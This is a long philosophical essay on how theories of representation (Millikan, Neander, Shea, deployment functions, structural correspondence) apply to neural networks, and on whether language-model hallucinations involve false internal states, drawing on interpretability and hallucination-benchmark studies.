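Training could avoid the objection about beliefs if success didn't depend on a person's judgement, as when a robot's gripper either picks up a cup or misses it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that some robots come close to this, citing vision-language-action models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images, language, records of the robot's own position and sequences of actions. They argue that training keeps at least some of these models' states because those states help to choose actions that bring about a certain result in the world.

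A body or a camera isn't enough by itself. In the earlier system SayCan, a language model broke instructions into simple steps for a robot, but nobody trained the model further on whether the steps worked. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the robot therefore added nothing to what the model's states were about. They have similar doubts about CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, because its training had no clear standard of success beyond the matching itself.

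How far robots escape the objection depends on what their loss measures. If a robot learns by copying recorded movements, the loss measures how far its movement differs from the demonstrator's, so matching a clumsy demonstration counts as success. If it learns from whether the cup ended up in the gripper, success depends on the cup's position. Even then, the training may not distinguish cups from other objects of the same shape and weight, so replacing the rater with feedback from the world doesn't remove the ambiguity shown by the husky example.

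### Duplicates, prompts and edited weights

States with no selection history of their own show how much each theory depends on one. Networks usually start with random weights, so an untrained copy of the dog classifier could by chance start at 0.88 and −0.12, the values the trained one reached after three pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the same coincidence in a language model, which they call Swamp LLM after Swampman. It would give the same answers as the trained model, but they hold that its states would be about nothing, because no history determines which of its outputs count as successes.

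They also say that the duplicate would have no informational links to the world at the moment of its creation. This part of the reply seems weaker, because as soon as somebody gave the duplicate a prompt, its states would vary with the text exactly as the original's do, so the argument must rest mainly on the missing selection history.

In a variant of the case, a model goes through pre-training only and happens to end up with the weights of a fully fine-tuned model. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that it has whatever content pre-training can provide but lacks the content that fine-tuning gave the other model. Two models with the same weights could therefore give the same false answer, and only one of them would have a false state. When a company loads a model onto a thousand servers, however, the copies share the original's history, because their weights come from its training.

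They say that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give the accidental duplicate functions. But the duplicate might already answer the new examples so well that the updates hardly changed it. It would then acquire functions only if feedback can give a state a function by leaving it unchanged. Weight decay would make that possibility easier to accept, because the duplicate's weights would shrink unless training on the examples kept restoring them.

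States that form within a prompt raise a different problem, since the weights don't change while a model is answering. Most of these states are unproblematic, because the selection history belongs to the type of state. A frog's detection of a fly has such a history even if the frog has never met that fly before. Similarly, if a story says that Ann put a cup in the left-hand drawer, the cup is new to the model, but training may well have shaped the model to keep track of where things are in a story.

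A task the model was not trained on is a harder case. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite an experiment in which a prompt gave a few examples matching colour words with points in a colour space, such as "cyan" with 0, 100, 100. They suggest that a model may in effect optimise towards the task the examples define, and so select among its own activation patterns while it reads. Their suggestion relies on a disputed account of how models learn from prompts. Cojocariu thinks such cases are even more clearly confined to language than ordinary training is.

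A simpler explanation is that pre-training rewarded states that fitted whatever pattern the earlier text had set up. On this account, that general function and the examples in the prompt together set the standard of correctness for a state for "cyan". If the prompt paired the colour words with the wrong points, a model that continued the pattern would complete the task correctly but misplace the colours. Whether the state is correct in that case depends on whether its function is to continue the pattern or to track colours.

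Engineers can also change weights directly, for example by editing a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the edit triggers a state that training gave the function of indicating that something is in Rome, the state keeps that function and misrepresents the tower's location. An injury can similarly make a normal type of state occur at the wrong time. If the edit instead creates a type of state that never occurred in training, past selection gives it no function, though the engineers' purpose might.

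Merging combines the weights of two networks, often by averaging them. The dog classifier has weights of 0.50 and 0.50 after its first picture, and 0.88 and −0.12 after all three. Averaging these two versions gives 0.69 and 0.19, weights that no training run produced. An empty snowfield then gives a p of 0.55, so D occurs. On Shea's theory, D meant "dog" in both versions, so it is reasonable to say that the merged classifier inherits this content and is wrong about the snowfield. On Neander's theory, D meant "dog shape or snow" in one version and "dog shape" in the other, so the merged state has no settled content.

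Inheritance of content is easier to defend when one component stays unchanged. Systems such as Flamingo and LLaVA connect an image encoder to an existing language model whose weights stay fixed. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the combined system inherits whatever content the language model already had.

The table applies the main theories to these cases. Most of the verdicts are extensions, since the theories' authors were writing about organisms.

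| Account | After ordinary training | Chance duplicate | State formed in a prompt | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Can be wrong, if learning counts as selection | Cannot be wrong | Can be wrong, if training favoured the mechanism that forms it | Can be wrong, by the function its type already had |
| Neander | Can be wrong about the cues that training made it respond to | Cannot be wrong | Can be wrong, if training favoured responses of that type | Can be wrong, if the edit makes it occur without its usual cue |
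| Dretske (1988) | Can be wrong, if it strictly indicated something in training and this explains its control of the output | Cannot be wrong until it learns | Can be wrong about a new task only if adapting to a prompt is learning | The edit alone gives it no new content |
| Garson | Has functions, so far as weights or units compete | No functions until further training | No new functions from the prompt alone | No new functions until further training |
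| Shea | Can be wrong | Cannot be wrong until feedback stabilises an outcome | Can be wrong, if it helps to achieve an outcome that training stabilised | Can be wrong, by the standard of the training or of the editor's design |
| Cummins | Can be wrong, relative to a chosen capacity | The same | The same | The same |

Theories that tie functions to survival imply little about any of these networks, because a false answer doesn't endanger the network that gives it, except indirectly, in that its owners may replace it. Bickhard's account is harder to apply, because it requires that a system can detect when its own anticipation has failed. During training, a separate algorithm compares the prediction with the target and changes the weights. Within a conversation, a user's correction becomes part of the prompt and can change the model's later answers. If this counts as detecting an error, the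 chance duplicate can do it just as well as the model with a history.

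## Standards of correctness taken from design, use and structure, 2024 to 2026

On etiological accounts, the standard of correctness comes from a network's training, so a network whose weights came about by chance can't make errors. Yet people can usually tell what an artefact is for without knowing its history. If an animal shelter installed the chance duplicate of the dog classifier in its camera, the duplicate's job would be to find dogs, and labelling an empty snowfield "dog" would be a failure even on its first day. Some recent accounts base the standard on present facts about what people use a network for, what it predicts, or how the structure of its states matches the world.

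### Parts that nobody designed

In an ordinary artefact, the designer's plan usually settles what each part is for. A watchmaker fits a spring because she believes it will drive the gears. The philosopher Hurshman argued in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the parts of opaque neural networks have no functions of this kind. According to Iwan Williams's summary in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), this is because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. They choose the layers and the loss, and training determines the rest. The people who built the cat detector may never have known that K existed, in which case they can't have meant it to indicate cats.

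There are two problems with saying that K gets its function later, when researchers find it with a probe and start calling it a cat detector. K would have made no errors before the discovery, even if it had been opening a pet door to raccoons for months. And if the researchers mistook K for an ear detector, its function would be to indicate ears. If functions that come from design require beliefs about each part, Hurshman's conclusion seems right.

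Williams rejects that condition. His reply, which ESPP's *programme draft* lists for the July 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, defines deployment functions in two steps:

1. An AI system has a deployment function to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing.
2. A component has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to a deployment function of the system.

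Only the first step involves anyone's intentions. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next token. Its components then get their functions from what they contribute to answering questions, whether or not anyone knows what those contributions are.

Williams compares such components to certain minerals in Roman marine concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. These minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the structures help it do so. Williams contends that forming them was therefore the minerals' function. The comparison is also apt because the minerals came from reactions between water and rock, so no Roman put them in as finished parts, just as no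 engineer put K into its network.

The definition partly solves the disjunction problem. K's firing at cats helps the pet door admit only cats, while its firing at raccoons doesn't, so "cat" describes K's contribution better than "cat or raccoon of that sort". The definition less clearly explains why K's function should be to indicate cats rather than things with a certain look, since K helps to let in cats by responding to how they look. Millikan and Neander disagreed over the same choice about the frog, and defining functions by use instead of history doesn't settle it. Someone who accepts deployment functions could borrow Shea's rule and choose the correlation that most directly explains success, which would favour "cat".

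Some components may contribute something that no ordinary word describes. One of the published replies to *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp* points out that a network with enough components, suitably arranged, could recognise objects perfectly even if each component responded to a jumble such as horses, cows at night, submarines and the back legs of tarantulas. Each component would help by narrowing down the possibilities. Its deployment function would be to indicate the whole jumble, so it would be correct when it fired in response to a submarine.

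### Three requirements

Williams argues that an account of functions for AI systems should provide a real norm, allow for misrepresentation, and be relevant to what researchers are trying to explain when they attribute content to a network's states.

Williams thinks Cummins's functions fail the first requirement because a part that stops making its usual contribution just has a different causal role. A pet door, by contrast, is supposed to keep raccoons out, so a part that lets them in is malfunctioning. However, the definition gives a component a function only if it contributes something, so a copy of K that was damaged before anyone installed it would have no function. Williams's phrase "characteristic contribution" suggests comparing the damaged copy with working ones, but a one-off network has no other copies to compare. Godfrey-Smith's repair of Cummins's account has the same weakness.

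Williams holds that a component misrepresents if it has the deployment function of carrying information about something and fails to carry it. This definition covers too much. A component K might have the function of carrying information about cats. If a broken chip holds K at zero when a cat arrives, K fails to carry the information, but it hasn't fired, so nothing has false content. The definition may also cover too little, because K still carries correlational information about cats when it fires at a raccoon. It would be safer to say that K's function is to fire only when there is a cat, and that it misrepresents when it fires without one.

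The third requirement is the one supposed to favour deployment over training. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of networks, want to predict how models will fail, reduce bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. Williams observes that these aims have little to do with history. An engineer repairing a chatbot wants to know how its parts help it do its current job, which may differ from the one training rewarded.

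This is persuasive for explanations of success, but less so for some explanations of failure. After its first picture, the dog classifier treated snow as a sign of a dog. Suppose a larger network has learned to do the same and has a state that fires at snow. If people use the network to find dogs and the state only causes errors, it contributes nothing to that use and has no deployment function. Yet the natural explanation of the mistake is that the state correctly indicated snow and later layers wrongly treated snow as evidence of a dog. Training history can supply the content "snow", because the state once helped to lower the loss. According to the dialogue on misrepresentation, alignment researchers would like to read a system's goals off its physical states, and the goals they most need to find may be ones that work against every use people have for the system.

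### One set of weights in two deployments

If content depends on deployment, two copies of the same network can differ in content. Suppose a library uses a language model to answer visitors' questions, while a historian uses a copy to find out what most people who wrote its training text believed. When asked whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, both copies go through the same states and answer yes. A state that helps produce this answer may be false in the library's copy, where its function is to indicate facts, but true in the historian's, where it is meant to indicate what those writers believed.

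One objection is that the difference in content can't explain anything, because both copies do the same thing. But the purpose of content may be to explain success and failure, as it is for Shea, and the copies differ in that respect. The library's visitor leaves with a false belief about the Wall, while the historian leaves with a true one about the writers. Etiological theories also allow things that behave identically to differ in content, as the case of the chance duplicate shows.

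A more serious difficulty is that people may use a single copy for conflicting ends. The definition accepts what people design, deploy and use a system to do, without ranking the three. If a fraudster uses the library's chatbot to write believable lies, a false answer serves his purpose but not the library's. Ruyant's distinction between using a map and misusing it might help, but it requires norms of appropriate use, and somebody would have to say who sets them. Otherwise we have to say that the state is wrong relative to one use and right relative to another. Engineers can tolerate that because they generally know which use they care about, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped that a state had one content regardless of who was using it.

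### Whose error it is

The main objection to deployment functions is that they make error exist only for the users. The philosopher in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp* compares a language model's falsehoods to a false line in Wikipedia. He says that a state should misrepresent "by its own lights", and that a theory of content shouldn't rely on a further interpreter to decide whether the state is accurate. He suggests that a language model that outputs a falsehood may be doing well by its own lights, because it is predicting the next tokens successfully. Cojocariu has a stricter requirement. He holds that only organisms, and not things like pet doors, connect with the world in the relevant way, through encounters in which something matters to them.

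The comparison with Wikipedia overlooks a difference between K and a printed sentence. A sentence is about raccoons because of how people read it, and nothing in the encyclopedia depends on whether it is true. K does not need a human reader, since later layers respond to it, and whether the door admits the right animals depends on whether K's firings coincide with cats. The users supply only the door's purpose, and the network's organisation determines what K must match for the door to serve it. Users can therefore be wrong about K's content, or know nothing about it, as the Romans knew nothing about their minerals.

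Predicting tokens is not obviously the network's own end either, because engineers chose that loss. Anyone who says that a language model meets its own standard when it predicts a popular falsehood has to explain why an aim engineers set in training belongs to the model, while one they set at deployment doesn't. The likely answer is that the training aim shaped the weights. That is a reason to prefer etiological functions, but it doesn't show that the standard originated in the network.

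Another reply is that the standard can come from the artefact's own mechanisms. *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum on AI and rationality, argues that compensatory mechanisms can imply a correctness condition even if no designer had one in mind. The mechanisms work together to keep the system connected to the same thing, and the system is broken or has been fooled when it loses that connection. Suppose the pet door also weighs each animal and adjusts the layers that produce K whenever the weight doesn't fit a cat. It would then be correcting K by a standard present in its own workings. But most networks in use have fixed parameters and no such mechanism. Even in this door, the scales can't correct K for a raccoon that weighs as much as a cat, so it is disputable whether the mechanism keeps K tied to cats or to animals of a certain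 weight.

Deployment functions explain the contents of a network's states by people's intentions, which already have content, so they don't explain where content comes from in the first place. The explanation isn't circular as long as those intentions don't depend on the network's states. But a philosopher who wants to explain all content in physical terms will still need another theory for the content of people's intentions.

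### Error as wrong prediction

Another published reply to the dialogue on misrepresentation proposes a standard of correctness based on an observer's predictions, without appeal to users or history. Its example is the state that fires for horses and, one night, fires for a cow. The firing is mistaken if and only if it leads the observer to make bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. If the observer confidently expects a horse and the light shows a cow, the observer was wrong. If the observer predicted a 50 per cent chance of brown fur and a 50 per cent chance of black and white patches, the state may simply mean "horse or cow at night". The reply holds that a category can't be right or wrong apart from the predictions people base on it.

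This resembles the tests proposed by Bickhard and by Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, and it has an attractive answer to the disjunction problem, because the two candidate contents lead to different expectations. It works less well for networks that predict in probabilities. Suppose K belongs to a network that predicts the next frame of a film in which every cat has a plain tail and every raccoon a ringed one. As before, K fires at 95 cats and 5 raccoons. Each time, the network gives a plain tail a probability of 95 per cent. Its average loss over the 100 firings is about 0.29 bits, and no predictor that knows only that K has fired could do better. The loss on each raccoon is high, at 4.3 bits, but a ringed tail doesn't refute a well-judged forecast that gave it a 5 per cent chance.

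If the network instead gave a plain tail 99.9 per cent, its average loss would rise to about 0.50 bits, and we could fairly call its predictions bad. But it would be just as overconfident on the 95 occasions when a cat appeared as on the five when a raccoon did. By this test, then, there is no error in the first case and an error in all 100 firings in the second. To pick out the five raccoons, we would have to choose a probability high enough to count as a flat prediction.

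On this account, an error is a mismatch between a prediction and what happens, which is a clear standard once we know what the prediction is about. A language model predicts tokens, so its errors are about text. One contributor to the discussion accepts a similar standard for people, arguing that anyone who thought Santa Claus was green, furry and hated fun would be wrong because they would badly predict what others say about him. The contributor tentatively concludes that our beliefs are never directly about the world, only about how our observations bear on later ones.

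That is a serious drawback. Another contributor mentions a man in 1970 who correctly identifies a campfire but believes it is releasing phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. He may predict the heat and smoke well and still be wrong about fire. Some experiment would arguably surprise him, but an observer of a network with fixed inputs has to choose which imaginary experiments count.

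Another suggestion in the same discussion is that future selection determines whether a state was malfunctioning. If a state fires at a cow one night, a friend says "That was a cow; you can tell from the horns", and the state then stops firing at cows, it was malfunctioning that night. For a network, this would make today's errors depend on whether its owners later retrain it, and a model about to be retired could never be wrong because no retraining would follow.

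### Structure that a system exploits

A map that puts two places too far apart is wrong even if nobody makes a prediction. Williams applies this idea to language models in an earlier paper, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models* (2025). A structural correspondence pairs internal states with outside things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. The paper cites a study of models including BERT, in which words for similar colours produced similar activation vectors. The match with a standard three-dimensional map of colour was modest but statistically significant.

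Such matches are too common to give states content by themselves. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this has nothing to do with how the frog catches flies. Williams therefore also requires that the system exploit the match. Later processing must be sensitive to the relations among the states, and the system's success at its task must depend on how closely those relations match the outside structure. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that philosophy and neuroscience have often confused functional and relational notions of representation. Williams's account uses both, since the match is relational and its exploitation is functional.

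Some evidence supports the first condition. Merullo and colleagues found that a language model asked for the capital of Poland added a particular vector at certain layers, which changed its likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector during other prompts, "China" tended to become "Beijing" and "Somalia" to become "Mogadishu". Adding the vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Williams speculates that such models may compute the step from France to Paris and take the same step from Poland.

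The second condition requires a task, and the choice of task can reverse the verdict on an answer. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, hardly anyone hears of it, and a model goes on answering "Warsaw". If its task is to name capitals, it has failed. If its task is to predict what people write, it has succeeded. In 2025, Williams took the task from training: probable text for a model with only pre-training and, as Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, true answers for one whose fine-tuning rewarded them. Deployment functions would give different results:

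| Model that answers "Warsaw" | Task taken from training | Task taken from deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only, used to answer factual questions | Success | Failure |
| Fine-tuned for truth, used to answer factual questions | Failure | Failure |
| Fine-tuned for truth, used to predict what people write | Failure | Success |

Williams proposes an experiment that could help show which structure a model exploits. Texts often mention Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, though the capitals are Canberra and Abuja. The experimenter would adjust a layer so that its states match the real capitals more closely, then adjust it to match the common word pairs instead, and see which change improves performance more. A model with only pre-training might still use the real capitals. To imitate someone with poor geography, for instance, it might first compute the true answer and then change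 it.

But whether a change to the states improves the model's answers also depends on the standard used. Suppose that eight of ten countries have capitals that are also their most-mentioned cities. The model gets these eight right, but for Australia and Nigeria it names neither the capital nor the most-mentioned city. Moving the states towards the real capitals might raise the number of true answers from eight to ten, while moving them towards the most-mentioned cities might raise the number of most probable answers from eight to ten, so each change would look better by its own measure. Williams notes that Chen and colleagues faced this difficulty in 2023, when they pushed two models' states away from the correct latitude and longitude of cities and the models became much worse at naming the right countries. Neither model had been fine-tuned on human feedback, so on Williams's 2025 view Chen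 and colleagues should have scored how probable the answers were, not whether they were true. They also did not test whether a structure of word pairs would have mattered more.

A state's structure determines how the state would be wrong, such as by putting Tokyo too far west, but not which structure it is supposed to match. For example, a state that leads from Australia to Sydney is a bad map of capitals, even though it is a good map of word pairs. The standard depends on the task, which is set by training or deployment. If deployment sets it, the task is at least a fact about how people use the system, whereas Harding lets the researcher stipulate it.

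### Content as an aid to explanation

Pragmatists about content think that stipulating is closer to the truth. On their view, we attribute content to a state because this helps us explain or predict something, and there may be no further fact about what the state means. Rosa Cao's 2022 work is an example. Two of the replies to *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp* contain similar views about networks. According to one, a network's parts have no single right semantics, and researchers only need descriptions that cover the network's behaviour. According to the other, the claim that a feature is about the Golden Gate Bridge is shorthand for predictions about what researchers would see, for example if they removed the feature and asked a question whose answer was the bridge.

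A pragmatist can say that K is wrong about the five raccoons because "a cat detector that certain raccoons fool" is a useful description. It is easy to remember, it identifies what an engineer should fix, and it fits how the later layers use K's firings. "A detector of cats and raccoons of that sort" predicts the same firings but doesn't indicate that anything needs fixing. The pragmatist can also accept "snow" as the content of the state that caused the dog classifier's mistake, since this explains the mistake, even though the state didn't help the classifier find dogs.

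The standard for calling K wrong then comes from the interests of whoever is explaining the system, who needn't be one of its users. A description of K still explains nothing if the network doesn't use K. But "cat" and "cat or raccoon of that sort" both meet this condition, so a pragmatist has to say that K made five mistakes for the engineer who repairs the door and none for a biologist who wants to know which animals K responds to.

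## Whether hallucinated outputs are misrepresentations

An engineer and a biologist may count K's mistakes differently, but there is less room to disagree about whether a sentence is false. If a chatbot tells a user that a woman was born on 3 July when she was born on 12 October, the sentence is false by the conventions of English, whatever state produced it. The model may have had the wrong date, had the correct date but given a different one, or had no date until it produced the sentence.

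### Whether the sentence means anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that the hallucinated sentence is even false, strictly speaking. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, and conclude that her intention helps determine what the ambiguous word "bat" means in her sentence. They extend the argument to all words, because marks and sounds have no meaning of their own and a speaker must intend to follow the conventions of one language rather than another. This intention can be implicit, but they think a language model lacks even an implicit one, because training teaches it only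 which tokens tend to go together.

One of their supporting reasons is weak. They point out that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket, which is true of the vector that enters the first layer. But *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) describes how later layers replace it with a vector that depends on the surrounding words, so the model's later states can differ for the two kinds of bat. That doesn't show that the model intends anything, but it removes one reason for saying that nothing inside the model could settle the ambiguity.

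Grindrod agrees that pre-training doesn't give a model's states functions that concern the world. He argues that a model's outputs can be meaningful anyway, because speakers rely on a language that already exists. On an account he adapts from the philosopher Gareth Evans, some people are "producers" for a name, because they deal with the thing it names and can add to what the community knows about it. Others are only "consumers". Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" but can still use it to talk about Aristotle. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use.

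He reaches the same conclusion from Millikan's theory of language. Words and grammatical forms persist because they are useful to both speakers and hearers, and the function of a declarative sentence is to give the hearer a true belief. A sentence gets this function from the history of its parts, so it has the function even when it fails to produce a true belief. A model's words are copied from past uses, which help to explain why the model produces them, whereas an ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand has copied nothing.

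Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond to such arguments by saying that borrowing a word's meaning requires an intention to borrow it. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. The name has the same history, but this person isn't talking about the emperor. Their reply is weaker when a model answers a question, because the question has usually settled who and what the answer is about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves allow that an output could get its interpretation from the user's prompt.

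Grindrod's view also fits better with how people treat a wrong answer, since a user who writes 3 July in a calendar has got a false belief from the sentence in the ordinary way. But neither view decides whether the model's states are false, because both are about the sentence. On Grindrod's view, the sentence gets its meaning from English, and on the opposing view it has no meaning.

### False answers and unsupported ones

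Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, define a hallucination as a claim that a reader takes the output to make but that an ideally careful person could not draw from reliable sources. A hallucination can therefore be true, as when the sources don't mention the woman and the model happens to guess her birthday correctly as 12 October. If every reliable source mistakenly gives the date as 3 July, a model that repeats it gives a false answer but doesn't hallucinate. The definition refers only to sources and a reader's interpretation, so one can apply it without knowing anything about the model's states.

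Kalai and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training text or the world. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The prompt contains the answer, but the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D.

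*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question from errors that recur under every phrasing. When rephrasing works, the model could already produce the right answer with the same weights and no new information, so the wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacked the fact. The model may have failed to retrieve the fact, or it may have had an internal state that represented the fact but that the output didn't follow.

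Hallucination remains common in current models. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares models, runs a test of factual knowledge that adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. On the company's current list, GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 67 per cent, with a score of 43. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore answered about 24 per cent of the questions wrongly and declined about 9 per cent, a hallucination rate of nearly three-quarters. A small model, MiniCPM5-1B, has the lowest hallucination rate, 1 per cent. This means that it nearly always declines when it can't answer correctly, but the rate doesn't measure how much the model knows.

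Models also invent software packages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) collected about 40,000 answers from each of five recent models and found that between 3.63 and 5.02 per cent of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. The best model in a 2024 study had a rate of 3.59 per cent. Models that reason at length seem to do better on some tests. In *HalluWorld* (2026), their error rates on questions about a computer terminal were 5.9 to 21.0 per cent, compared with 26.3 to 56.5 per cent for standard models. But the researchers let the reasoning models write up to 16,384 tokens and the others only 256, which explains part of the difference.

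### Four things that may have happened

All these rates count outputs, and the same false output can come from quite different states. The birthday example has at least four versions:

| Version | What happened inside the model |
|---|---|
| False state | A state had the content that she was born on 3 July |
| Correct state not followed | A state had the content that she was born on 12 October, or that "3 July" was doubtful, and the model answered "3 July" anyway |
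| Guess | No state was about her birthday, and the model completed the sentence with a plausible date |
| False confidence | A state had the content that the model knew the answer, and it didn't |

These can occur together. A model might guess because one of its states wrongly indicated that it knew the answer. The false sentence would then result from a false state, but that state would be about the model's own knowledge, not about the woman.

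### Names that a model recognises

The most detailed evidence for false confidence comes from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic researchers published in March 2025 on their website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They described the model's states in terms of features, which are patterns of activity that tend to occur with a recognisable kind of text. They traced which features had contributed to a given word of the answer, then tested the result by strengthening or weakening those features.

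The researchers began with Michael Batkin, a name the model has no information about. When they gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport he plays, the model responded with an apology that it couldn't find a record of him. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks something. For Michael Jordan, "known answer" and "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

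Interventions supported this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Weakening them during the question about Jordan sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical". An earlier paper by Ferrando and colleagues, *Do I Know This Entity?*, reported that similar changes could make a model refuse questions about people it recognized, or invent facts about people it didn't.

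The researchers also examined a hallucination they hadn't caused. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, who is less well known, it answered that it couldn't name one with confidence. For Karpathy, several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers weakened these features substantially, the "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually declined to answer. The researchers conclude that the model wrongly guessed, from the familiar name, that it would be able to name a paper.

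This resembles a correct intervention in Harding's sense, because changing the suspect state improved the output. But the changes had to be large compared with the features' ordinary activity, and some tests failed. For example, strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers say they have probably captured only part of the mechanism.

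Even if this account of the mechanism is right, the features are false only under one description of their content. They were wrong about Karpathy's papers if they mean "I know the answer", but right if they mean "I know this name", because the model does have information about Karpathy. This is a form of the disjunction problem, and the theories of function disagree about it as they did about the frog. On Millikan's theory, the features mean that the answer is available, because the later layers use them to determine whether the model answers, and this works well only when the model has the answer. On Neander's, they mean whatever training made them respond to, which may be just a familiar name.

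Other studies suggest that such states respond to familiarity. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compared famous, obscure and invented athletes, and found that a measure of familiarity gave similar scores to the obscure and invented ones. A state that responds to familiarity also needn't carry any particular fact. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes a small model that confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when the prompt is in Arabic. Changing the model's recognition features still affected its answers in the usual way, even though its stored fact was wrong.

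In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14 to 20 per cent of made-up names. If a "known name" state produced those claims, it was wrong even under the more modest description, unless the name happened to belong to a real person. But the study measured the models' claims, not their internal states, so the models may have claimed recognition without any such state.

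### Whether a state tracks the truth of an answer

A model might also have a correct state and still give a false answer. Researchers look for this with probes trained to tell true answers from false ones. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on four sets of questions. He reports AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen answer of one kind higher than a randomly chosen answer of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear probes on a single middle layer scored between 0.904 and 1.000, while methods that compared several sampled answers didn't exceed 0.541.

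A perfect score should make us suspicious, because the true and false answers in a test may differ in some way unrelated to truth. False answers might be longer, for example, or more oddly worded. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial questions, warns that progress in detecting hallucinations is highly sensitive to how researchers build and run their tests.

Another test is whether a model's states help detect errors beyond what can be detected from its outputs. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first built a strong detector from output-side information and then added the model's states. The AUROC rose by only about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice questions, so the states add some information about errors, but not much. This counts against the view that the model internally represents the truth while its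 output contradicts it, since a detector that could read such a state should have improved far more.

It also matters when the signal becomes available. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) identifies two sources of information about whether an answer is true. One depends on the flow of information from the question to the answer, and the other comes from the generated answer itself. A signal of the second kind can't have been available when the model generated its answer, so the model didn't fail to use it then. But the model could still have used it to correct the answer in the next sentence.

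There is better evidence that models fail to act on states about familiarity. In the study of athletes, a linear probe could tell famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of about 0.99, even in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Yet the main experiment, which included models of up to 11 billion weights, produced only two refusals, both from the largest model. The prompts didn't prevent refusal, since Gemma-4-12B, given the same prompts, refused in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes and 28 of 42 obscure ones, but for only 7 of 42 known ones. In the models that almost never refused, a state correctly marked the name as unfamiliar, but the answer didn't depend on it.

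*PhantomBench* (2026) found a similar gap using outputs alone. Models made something up in 33.4 per cent of cases when asked what a non-existent concept meant, and erred in 16.2 per cent when asked whether the concept existed. So a model can often deny that something exists when asked directly, and still explain it when the question implies that it exists. However, the two questions put the model into different states, and a correct state under one question doesn't prove that the same state was present and ignored under the other.

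It is harder to show that a model has a plainly false state about the subject itself. The best candidates are mistakes that recur however the prompt is worded, especially mistakes that also appear in the training text. The model that places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai may have a state that puts the tower there. But its behaviour fits either a state about the tower or a state about which words go together in Arabic, so whether the state is false depends on which of these it is supposed to track.

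### Guesses and facts seen once

Many hallucinations may involve no state about the fact in question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but he was born in the autumn. We would expect different dates if the model was guessing, but not if it had stored one wrong date and kept retrieving it.

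Kalai and colleagues explain why pre-training produces such guesses. They first relate generating text to the yes-or-no problem of classifying statements as valid or invalid, where half the examples are valid statements from the training text and half are random errors. A language model can serve as the classifier if we count a statement as valid whenever the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that the model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its misclassification rate. The model rarely misclassifies misspellings because it can learn the patterns of spelling. But there is no such pattern for birthdays, so if someone's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has no way to distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

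For arbitrary facts of this kind, the theorem gives a lower bound:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

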